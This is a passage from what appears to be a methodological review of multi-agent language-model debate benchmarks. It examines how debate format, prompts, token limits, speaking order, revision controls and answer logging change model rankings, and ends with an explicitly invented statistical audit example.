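Li and colleagues argue that weaker models are more easily misled by adversarial exchanges, but the detailed scores support this only partly. Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B are similar in size and scored about the same on maths when working alone. In the adversarial format, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75.0% to 40.6% on the MATH benchmark, while InternLM3-8B rose from 74.4% to 76.4%. On the five benchmarks without maths, both lost a little over five points. General ability does not explain why only Qwen2.5-7B got worse at maths.

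The results on questions with images fit the argument even less well. Adversarial debate raised the average score of LLaVA-Next-7B, by far the weakest model on these questions, from 19.0% to 21.4%. It lowered the score of InternVL3-8B, the strongest model when answering alone, from 49.7% to 39.1%. The two formats also differed in the number of agents, the number of rounds and the prompts, so the assigned roles may not have caused the change in the gaps.

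In *Town Hall Debate Prompting*, Sandwar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had one model play every debater and found that larger models gained more from this. A single prompt told the model to invent a panel of experts, have them argue for three rounds and then take a vote. They tested it on 200 logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid from clues, such as clues about who lives in which house. They measured the gains against a prompt that gave one worked example and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

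With a panel of five, the share of puzzles solved rose from 28.9% to 37.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 22.3% to 24.0% for GPT-4o, but fell from 18.5% to 14.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 10.4 to 23.0 percentage points. Sandwar and colleagues report that the smaller model often went off on tangents or repeated the same mistakes.

These totals may overstate the gains of the two larger models. GPT-4o gave fewer blank or unreadable answers, down from 22.3% to 0.8%. Among its readable answers, the share that solved the puzzle fell from about 29% to 24%, although the puzzles it had left blank may have been harder. Claude's total does not match its separate scores for easy and hard puzzles. If 22% of the puzzles were easy, a share inferred from GPT-4o-mini's scores, Claude improved from 27% to 31%, half the reported gain. On a multiple-choice version with seven experts,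 GPT-4o-mini improved by 3.5 points, GPT-4o by 4 and Claude by 8. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have struggled mainly with running a debate and writing out a full grid in one response.

Ferreira and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave each debater an unusual persona, such as a Zen master who speaks only in riddles or a Soviet-era bureaucrat. Personas lowered average accuracy, and the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models (a rank correlation of 0.46), but individual models could depart sharply from this trend. On 100 arithmetic problems, Ministral-3-8B scored 96% in ordinary debate and 54% with personas, while phi-4 rose from 66% to 93%. The two models' prompts differed because the researchers picked the most dissimilar personas for each model separately. Even so, the choice of condition would determine which model a researcher judged better at arithmetic.

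### What agreement hides

When debaters converge on one answer, they get the same score, whichever of them was right at the start. In Vamosi and Forkert's study, the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek apparently shrank from 6.1 points before the debate to 2.0 after it. But the models still disagreed at the end on only 148 questions (1.5%), so their final accuracies on the same set of questions could differ by at most 1.5 points. The reported gap is larger, so the two final scores must cover different questions, presumably the debates that each model opened. If so, both scores measure the pair's performance, and the difference between them mostly reflects who spoke first.

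*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* mainly measures the accuracy of a team, but it also includes some results for each model. In its puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either, and the agents have to work out who is who. The usual team was GPT-5-nano, Qwen-turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each agent proposed a full solution, then the team discussed the characters one at a time and voted on each, with GPT-5 breaking ties. The researchers varied six factors:

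- the number of agents
- the mix of models
- whether agents saw each other's confidence
- the order in which they discussed the characters
- whether they went through the puzzle once or twice
- the number of characters in the puzzle

Teams solved 17.3% of four-character puzzles before the debate and 69.3% after it. For eight-character puzzles, the figures were 3.3% and 36.0%. In a regression, neither the order of discussion nor a second pass had a significant effect. The second pass added an estimated 1.9 points, with a standard error of 1.5. These estimates measure team accuracy, which might not change if a second pass helped one model and hurt another.

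Individual agents differ in ways that the team's score doesn't show. After starting a discussion in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time, GPT-5-mini 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.6%. Flash-Lite's rate changed with its teammates, so these rates are not fixed traits of the models.

Ferreira and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy. They sorted models into tiers by average accuracy on three benchmarks when answering alone. Strong models scored at least 85%, and weak ones scored below 60%. Each debate used three copies of the same model for three rounds, counting the first answers as a round, and each vote used nine independent answers. Averaging the published scores on those benchmarks within each tier shows how much debate changed the gaps.

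| Tier | Alone | Debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (10 models) | 89.2% | 90.1% | 89.3% |
| Middle (9 models) | 76.0% | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| Weak (4 models) | 47.5% | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| Strong minus weak | 41.7 | 27.8 | 25.4 |

The gap between the strong and weak tiers narrowed by about 14 points in debate and slightly more in a vote, so the exchange of arguments does not seem to be the cause. Strong models had little room to improve, and repeated sampling corrected some of the weak models' unreliable answers. Part of the narrowing is also statistical, because the researchers picked the weak models using the same solo scores that they used to measure the starting gap, and some of those scores were low by chance.

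For mixed teams, only the group's accuracy is available. Three strong models from different families averaged 93.7%, one strong and two weak models averaged 87.4%, and three weak models averaged 75.6%. These averages also include an easy arithmetic test. The 87.4% could mean that the strong model persuaded the weak ones or that the weak ones sometimes found the right answer themselves.

The round limit affected weak teams more than others. In a smaller test with ten mixed teams, the average rose from 84.6% with no exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed about level. The all-weak team rose from 61.5% to 74.2% after one exchange, then declined. This was a single team, but the result suggests that a limit of one exchange could make weak and strong teams look more alike than zero or several would.

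Whether a shared protocol favours strong models can depend on the debate format, the prompt and the judge. Round-table debate narrowed the gap between strong and weak models in this study, whereas the adversarial format and the town-hall prompt widened it in the others. Weak judges also narrowed the gap in Cao and Zhao's tournament.

### Limits on models that reason at length

A word or token limit is the most obvious way for a protocol to favour one style of reasoning over another. Two of the most informative direct tests of this began as mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues first ran their debates with context windows that were too small for some models. The context window is the total text a model can process at once, including the prompt and its own response. A debate's transcript grows every round, and five models that reason at length ran out of space. They returned empty answers in the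 last round, which the software marked as wrong.

Enlarging the window fixed this. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% with a window of about 16,000 tokens and 82% with about 131,000. Models whose transcripts already fitted gained nothing. Across the whole study, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before the correction and was level with it afterwards.

The same problem may have reversed the order of two models on MMLU-Pro, which the researchers did not rerun. Qwen3.5-27B scored 78% alone and 53% in debate, while Granite-4.1-8B scored 43% alone and 56% in debate. Ferreira and colleagues do not explain Qwen's fall, but empty answers are a likely cause.

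The second mistake was in the limit on thinking tokens per response. On GPQA, eight reasoning models got 4,096 tokens instead of the intended 40,960. The same limit did not penalise models that think briefly. It hurt independent answers more than debate, because a debater short of tokens could build on an answer another agent had already reached. With the low limit, debate led voting by 3.2 points on average across the 23 models. With the intended limit, it trailed by 0.6, and neither difference was significant. Some of the affected models gained as many as 34 points in the vote under the intended limit.

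Some limits do not have this effect. *KnowMT-Bench (2025)*, which tests long conversations without debate, doubled the limit for the reasoning model QwQ-32B from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. The model's answers became less factual, and it did not hallucinate meaningfully less. In *Think More or Read More? (2026)*, 7-billion-parameter models stopped benefiting from more reasoning after roughly 270 to 540 tokens. Debate accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.3% with windows from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens, presumably because these models wrote too little to fill even the smallest window.

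A group's accuracy can also hide the effect of a limit on individual models. *WISE (2025)* varied the token limit from 512 to 8,192 in debates between different models. The models' individual scores changed substantially, but the group's accuracy barely did, apparently because the models made up for each other's errors.

Models can learn to work within a token limit. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate (2025)*, models trained on debates with a 256-token limit gave more readable answers within it. They were still more accurate than before training when the limit doubled, so they had learned more than brevity. But a score under a tight limit partly reflects whether a model has practised working within one.

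None of these experiments limited the visible argument while leaving private reasoning unlimited, as a rule of 100 or 150 words per speech can do. There is therefore only indirect evidence that such a rule penalises models that reason at length. The debates between DeepSeek and Qwen suggest that it could even favour some of them. DeepSeek reasoned about as long as Qwen in private but wrote much shorter replies, so a limit on speeches would have restricted Qwen more.

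### One prompt for all or one for each

If a shared prompt can favour some models, researchers could tune the prompt for each model instead. *Optimization before Evaluation (2026)* argues that anyone choosing a model for an application should do this, because they will tune the prompt anyway. In its tests, which did not involve debate, rankings with tuned prompts correlated only weakly with rankings from the default prompt. On average, more than a quarter of model pairs changed order (Kendall's tau below 0.5). In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models (2025)*, the best prompts raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks. Smaller open models gained more than OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, so the usual prompt had put them at a disadvantage.

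The case for a shared prompt is that tuning prompts for each model adds a new source of unfairness. A developer with more time or money can search through more prompts, and the score then reflects that effort as well as the model's ability. *One prompt is not enough (2026)* simulated this on a leaderboard of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. The rankings changed when one model was given its best prompt and the others kept their defaults.

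Partial tuning can happen without anyone intending to favour a model. Sandwar and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.5 for Claude because it generally gave better results in their trials, but had the two OpenAI models always choose the most likely next token. Both the town-hall prompt and its baseline used these settings, so they do not explain Claude's gain from debate, though they may have affected its lead over the other models.

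Tuning is also harder to standardise in a debate than in an ordinary test. A debater's best prompt may depend on its opponent and its judge, so tuning one model can change the scores of the others. If each model's developer tunes against a particular judge, the prompts may come to suit that judge's preferences without improving the arguments. A tuned prompt can also fail on a new model, as Smit and colleagues found when they moved their agreement setting from GPT-3.5 to Mixtral.

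How much a shared prompt affects rankings depends on how far apart the models are. *MÖVE (2026)*, a German benchmark for public-sector tasks, tested 15 models with three versions of its prompts. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Models in the middle of the ranking often changed places, while the top and bottom groups stayed apart. If the same held for debate, a shared prompt would separate strong models from weak ones but would not reliably rank close competitors. Debate may well be more sensitive to wording, since the prompt affects every turn and each reply becomes part of the next prompt.

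A shared prompt shows how models compare for someone who will use that prompt or a similar one, while tuned prompts show what each model can do after a certain amount of tuning. Comparing models with tuned prompts is fair only if every model gets the same amount. A shared prompt that a researcher developed on one of the competing models provides neither comparison, because only that model has had any tuning.

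## How to test whether a result depends on the protocol

Researchers can learn how much the protocol affected the scores only by changing it and running the models again, whether they use one prompt for all models or tune one for each. The tests below start with a simple comparison of protocols, then add controls for wording, speaking order, the chance to reconsider an answer, and software defaults.

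### Change the protocol and keep the models

The simplest test is to change one part of the protocol while keeping the models, questions and sampling settings fixed. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) used this test, varying what agents could see. Three open models read about a world event and forecast its effect on US inflation. Each debate had two rounds, including the initial forecasts. Each protocol ran on the same 20 events with the same five random seeds, giving 100 debates per protocol.

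The study measured how often an agent named a peer while taking a stance on that peer's claims, and how far the forecasts converged. Convergence is the fraction by which the variance of the forecasts fell between the rounds, or zero if the variance rose.

| What each agent saw | Turns that took a stance on a peer | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages from the same round | 32.0% | 0.434 |
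| Messages from the previous round | 28.2% | 0.359 |
| Messages from the previous round, while a judge reordered the agents and silenced the lowest-ranked one | 25.6% | 0.647 |
| Nothing from other agents | – | 0.325 |

Zargari Marandi compared the protocols with paired permutation tests. This kind of test repeatedly swaps the two protocols' labels at random within each matched pair of debates and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. The protocol with the judge converged significantly more than the other three. The other two debate protocols did not converge significantly more than agents that saw nothing.

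Agents that never see each other can appear to converge because the measure counts every fall in variance but treats every rise as zero. If all three forecasts were random draws from the same normal distribution in both rounds, convergence would average 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. Without the no-contact condition, a reader might have taken 0.359 as evidence of persuasion. If one agent is silenced and the final variance covers only the other two, chance alone gives between 0.42 and 0.46, depending on the formula for variance. Part of the judge-controlled protocol's lead may therefore come from having one fewer forecast to compare.

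The tests also treat the 100 debates as independent, although each event was used in five of them, so the p-values are probably too small. The study did not measure the accuracy of the forecasts.

A comparison like this shows how a protocol affects one set of models. To find out whether the protocol changes how models rank, the evaluator has to run each competing model under each protocol, much as Elasky and colleagues ran two judges with two prompts.

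### Reword the prompts

The next test replaces each prompt with several rewordings meant to keep its meaning. The evaluator writes them before seeing any scores, runs every model with every wording on the same questions, and reports the lowest, median and highest scores. If the evaluator then recommends the best wording, its score should come from questions that were not used to choose it.

Scores would vary somewhat even if the wording had no effect. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same 198 graduate-level science questions three times, using an identical prompt and temperature 0, which should make its answers most repeatable. Pairs of answers to the same question still differed in 22.4% of comparisons. An evaluator should therefore run at least one wording several times to see how much of the spread comes from rerunning the model.

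The range of scores also tends to grow as the evaluator adds wordings. Suppose five wordings have no effect, and a model scores about 60% with each on a different set of 200 questions. The highest and lowest scores would still be about eight points apart on average. Using the same questions for every wording removes much of this variation.

It is hard to know in advance whether two wordings are equivalent. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its earlier answer and asked it either to answer the question "again" or to "reconsider" it. The model changed 8.8% of its answers with "again" and 16.7% with "reconsider". Among agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 29.2% switched to a peer's answer with the original debate prompt and 25.6% with a paraphrase of the whole prompt. The margin of error on the first figure is about plus or minus five points, so this difference could be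 due to chance.

Every model in the comparison needs to be tested with every wording, because a change in wording can affect models in opposite directions. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues showed each model a message from one peer supporting a wrong answer. One version only asserted that the answer was correct. Another added text that looked like reasoning but did not help solve the problem.

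| Model | Adopted the wrong answer after a bare assertion | Adopted it after empty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 37.8% | 36.4% |

The researchers had picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how easily they are misled. But all three models read the same messages, and the empty reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. Someone who tested only GPT-4o would have predicted the wrong direction for DeepSeek.

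Rerunning a debate with paraphrased prompts shows how much the result varies across those paraphrases, but they cannot cover every reasonable prompt. If one person wrote all the paraphrases, they may share a feature that favours one model.

### Reverse the speaking order

When agents speak in turn, the evaluator can rerun every debate in the opposite order. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested this with two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, which spoke for four rounds and then voted. Only the first speaker's opening answer was independent. Ten combinations of models on four benchmarks gave 40 matched comparisons.

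The debates got 68.8% of questions right when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last, but that model's influence changed much more. When the two models' solo answers differed and the debate ended on one of them, it was the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last.

Xu and colleagues call this first-speaker bias, but a strong model that speaks last may also face a majority. It has already read two messages from copies of the same weaker model, which may well agree with each other. Placing the strong model between the two weaker ones would help to separate the effect of speaking late from the effect of facing a majority.

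Prompt wording can offset some of the disadvantage of having the strong model speak last. When Xu and colleagues prompted the strong model in that position to be less agreeable, the debate's accuracy rose by 1.6 points, about 70% of the difference between the two orders. They tried these personality prompts only with the strong model last. The same prompt might have no effect, or even lower accuracy, if that model spoke first, so an evaluator has to test combinations of wording and order.

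Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found an order effect that seems to be the opposite. The agents first answered independently, and each then read the others' answers as a list. Accuracy was highest when the researchers put the right answers at the end of the list, which they call "Truth Last". The improvement was up to 22% according to the abstract and up to 24.4% according to the text. For GPT-4o-mini it was only 3.2% to 4.0%.

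The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of order. In Xu and colleagues' debates, the first speaker affects what everyone else writes. In Zhang and colleagues' debates, the first answers are already written, so the order only determines which ones an agent reads last. An evaluator therefore needs to say whether "order" means speaking order or reading order, and to reverse each one separately. When Hao and colleagues shuffled the reading order for GPT-4o, the share of agents switching to a peer's answer changed little, from 29.2% to 27.2%.

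"Truth Last" also requires an answer key, so it measures how much the order could matter but can't be used on new questions. As a substitute, Zhang and colleagues put the answer with the most support last. On logic puzzles, this raised accuracy by 8.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

### Ask for second thoughts without the peers

A debate lets agents read each other's answers, but it also gives them another attempt at the question. To separate these effects, the evaluator can save the agents' first answers and run the revision twice from that point, once with the agents seeing each other's answers and once with each agent seeing only its own.

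Hao and colleagues tested how often agents change their answers with and without seeing their peers' responses. They gave five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The agents disagreed on 1,048 of these questions, and the researchers asked them to answer 1,040 of those again. The agents changed 37% of their answers even when they saw nothing from their peers, 47% when they saw their peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw the reasoning.

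| | Accuracy of the vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Each agent reconsiders alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Agents see each other's answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Agents see answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

A researcher who compared the debate only with the first vote would have credited it with a gain of 1.1 points. The agents achieved the same gain by reconsidering alone, using far fewer tokens. Compared with private reconsideration, seeing each other's reasoning made 107 group answers right and 107 others wrong. The 95% interval for the net difference ran from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so a small benefit from the exchange remains possible.

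*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) counts collapses (where debate turns a right majority wrong) separately from corrections (where it turns a wrong majority right). For example, the accuracy of three copies of GLM-4.6 fell from 76.0% to 75.5% on 200 questions because there were six collapses and only five corrections.

The researchers planned to include 18 models in their main study but obtained usable results for 14. These came from seven families, and six of the 14 were Qwen models. Because related models may behave alike, the main analysis averaged the results within each family, which left seven data points. It tested whether a model's readiness to change its answer under pressure, measured before any debate, predicts how often its debates collapse. The rank correlation was 0.89 (p = 0.012), but after adjusting for the models'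 initial accuracy it was 0.77 and no longer significant (p = 0.088).

In 6,525 debates between copies of open models, Li and colleagues counted 251 collapses and 804 corrections, a net gain of 8.5 points over the first vote. These figures alone can't show how much of the gain came from the peers, so in a follow-up the researchers started debate and private revision from the same saved answers, with three agents and three revisions each. Debate was more accurate than private revision in all 12 settings, by 1.4 to 4.8 points.

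Much of that difference came from ties, which the follow-up counted as wrong. Agents revising alone ended with three different answers more often than debating agents did. When the researchers gave each tie the accuracy expected from picking one of the tied answers at random, revising alone ranged from 1.6 points worse than debate to 0.4 points better. Debate was still significantly better in seven of the 12 settings, so exchanging answers seems to have helped these models, but by less than the first comparison suggests.

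The follow-up also covered 11 settings with models that reason at length before answering. In all of them, collapses and corrections occurred, and debate produced more right answers than private revision. The difference was significant in seven settings. Ties again counted as wrong. On difficult maths problems, debate raised the accuracy of copies of gpt-oss-20b from 87.2% to 92.6%, and private revision got 50 fewer of the 1,324 problems right than debate did. Debate changed less when the models reasoned more beforehand. On MMLU-Pro, raising the same model's reasoning effort from low to medium increased first-vote accuracy from 69.2% to 74.6% and reduced both collapses and corrections.

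Private revision in this study used as many calls as the debate. The researchers did not test whether one agent with a longer reasoning budget would have done as well.

The control prompt's wording can also affect the result, as the difference between "again" and "reconsider" shows. A prompt that mentions a debate may also confuse an agent revising alone. Li and colleagues checked this with a neutral review prompt on two models, and private revision still scored about 2.5 points lower than debate when ties counted as wrong. The control also has to be run separately for each model. On the MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without seeing its peers' answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it could see the other answers, so seeing them may have made it less likely to change its own.

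### Log what the software did with each answer

If the software's default for unreadable answers differs from one round to the next, the result can look like a change of mind.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of model judges discuss which of two responses was better, for up to three rounds of rebuttal. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B discussed with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose 31.7 points from the first verdicts to the final ones. The software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for response A and replaced an unreadable later verdict with the previous one. It did not save the raw replies or note which verdicts were unreadable. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the gain came partly from these defaults, and they do not present it as an effect of debate.

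An invented example shows how this could happen. A judge is right 80% of the time when its verdict is readable, but 40% of its first verdicts are unreadable. If A is the right choice half the time, the software records a first-round accuracy of

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%.

If every verdict in the last round is readable, accuracy rises to 80%, although the judge has not changed its mind about anything.

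Even complete logs would not rule out the possibility that the weaker judge simply adopted the stronger one's verdict. When Qwen3-4B discussed with GLM-5.1, the pair reached 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The stronger judge's solo score is therefore the more demanding baseline.

Yang and colleagues recommend saving the raw replies, whether the software could read them, and the verdict from every round. With those records, an evaluator can apply a different rule to unreadable answers or ties without running the models again. The choice of rule can change the results a lot. In their main study, Li and colleagues broke ties by taking the first answer in alphabetical order, and they needed this rule for about 10% of the majorities in one subset. In three small tests with mixed groups of models, debate gained a net 14, 6 and 0 questions out of 200 with the alphabetical rule. When ties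 counted as wrong, the gains were 22, 8 and 7.

Logs show how much a result depends on the scoring rules. They cannot recover an answer that the model never gave clearly.

### How much difference chance can make

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 60% of 50 questions right, this is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069,

or 6.9 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 14 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. If two models each answered their own 50 questions, the margin on the difference between them would be about 19 points. With 200 questions each, it would be just under ten.

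Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this margin, because some questions are easy or hard for both. McNemar's test, a paired test that Yang and colleagues used to compare their judges, uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. It tests whether these questions split between the models more unevenly than would be likely by chance.

### A worked audit

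The following audit is invented. Models A and B each debate the same partner model on the same 200 questions, and each model's score is the number of its final answers that are right. The evaluator uses five prompt wordings, three round limits (2, 3 and 5, counting the first answers as a round) and two speaking orders, which gives 30 combinations. Each number is A's score minus B's, so a negative number means B is ahead.

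| Wording | 2 rounds, speaks first | 2 rounds, speaks last | 3 rounds, speaks first | 3 rounds, speaks last | 5 rounds, speaks first | 5 rounds, speaks last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 | +8 | +14 | +10 | +12 | +4 |
| 2 | +16 | +10 | +8 | +6 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | +22 | +14 | +12 | +8 | +6 | +4 |
| 4 | −4 | −8 | −6 | −10 | −14 | −12 |
| 5 | +10 | +6 | +12 | +2 | +8 | −2 |

A is ahead in 22 cells and B in 8. An evaluator who ran only one cell would have about a one-in-four chance of picking one where B leads. The count doesn't show how many of the reversals are real, because a lead of two questions means very little.

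Suppose both models score around 60%. If the evaluator treats their scores as independent, a lead has to be about 20 questions to be significant at the 5% level, and only the lead of 22 qualifies. Now suppose every cell has 40 questions that exactly one model gets right. A lead of 22 then means that A alone was right on 31 and B alone on nine (p = 0.0007). In a paired test, a lead of 14 is enough (27 to 13, p = 0.04), so five cells qualify, and B is ahead in one of them.

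Thirty tests at the 5% level would produce one or two significant results by chance even if the models were equally good. Holm's correction allows for this. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. A's lead of 22 is significant, since its p-value of 0.0007 is below the threshold of 0.0017. The next largest lead, 16, has a p-value of 0.017, which is above its threshold, so no other cell is significant.

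Six of the eight ranking reversals occur with wording 4. Testing the cells one at a time ignores this pattern, so it isn't enough to show that the ranking never really reverses. The evaluator can instead average the cells that share a setting and compare the averages.

| Comparison | A's average lead | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 4 against the other four | −4.5 against +4.4 points | 8.9 | 2.2 | Below 0.001 |
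| 2 rounds against 5 | +4.3 against +0.7 points | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| Speaking first against last | +3.9 against +1.3 points | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.08 |

These standard errors, also invented, come from calculating each difference for every question and measuring how much it varies across the 200 questions. The evaluator noticed wording 4 only after seeing the results, so the correction has to cover all seven comparisons that could have stood out: one for each wording, one for length and one for order. After the correction, wording 4 is still clearly different from the others. The effects of length and order are not established, although longer debates may well shrink A's lead.

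The audit therefore shows an interaction between model and wording, but it doesn't prove a reversal. If B's average lead of 4.5 points with wording 4 has a standard error of 2.7 points, its p-value is about 0.10. The true gap could be zero, or A could be slightly ahead. To settle this, the evaluator would need to run wording 4 on new questions.

The same 200 questions also appear in all 30 cells, so the evaluator cannot treat the 6,000 results as independent. A's average lead over the whole table is 2.6 points. If the results were independent, the standard error would be 0.6 points and the lead would look decisive. Calculated by question, the standard error might be 2.1 points, in which case the lead could easily be due to chance.

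With 50 questions, these standard errors would double. The p-value for wording 4 would be about 0.04 before correction and 0.3 after it, so an audit of that size would probably miss the one clear effect in this example.

Running every cell separately takes 12,000 debates. If the agents don't know the round limit, the evaluator can cut this to 4,000 by running only the five-round debates and also recording the answers after rounds 2 and 3. With more than two models, the evaluator could also use Kendall's tau to compare rankings between cells, as long as the report gives the gaps too.

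The logs might then show why wording 4 gives a different result. Suppose that with this wording 16 of A's 200 final answers are unreadable and count as wrong, while nearly all of B's are readable. If A would have been right on 60% of those 16, it lost about ten questions to formatting. B's average lead with wording 4 is nine questions, so fixing the format would leave the two models about level. Formatting would not explain why A still lacks the lead of about nine questions that it has with the other wordings.
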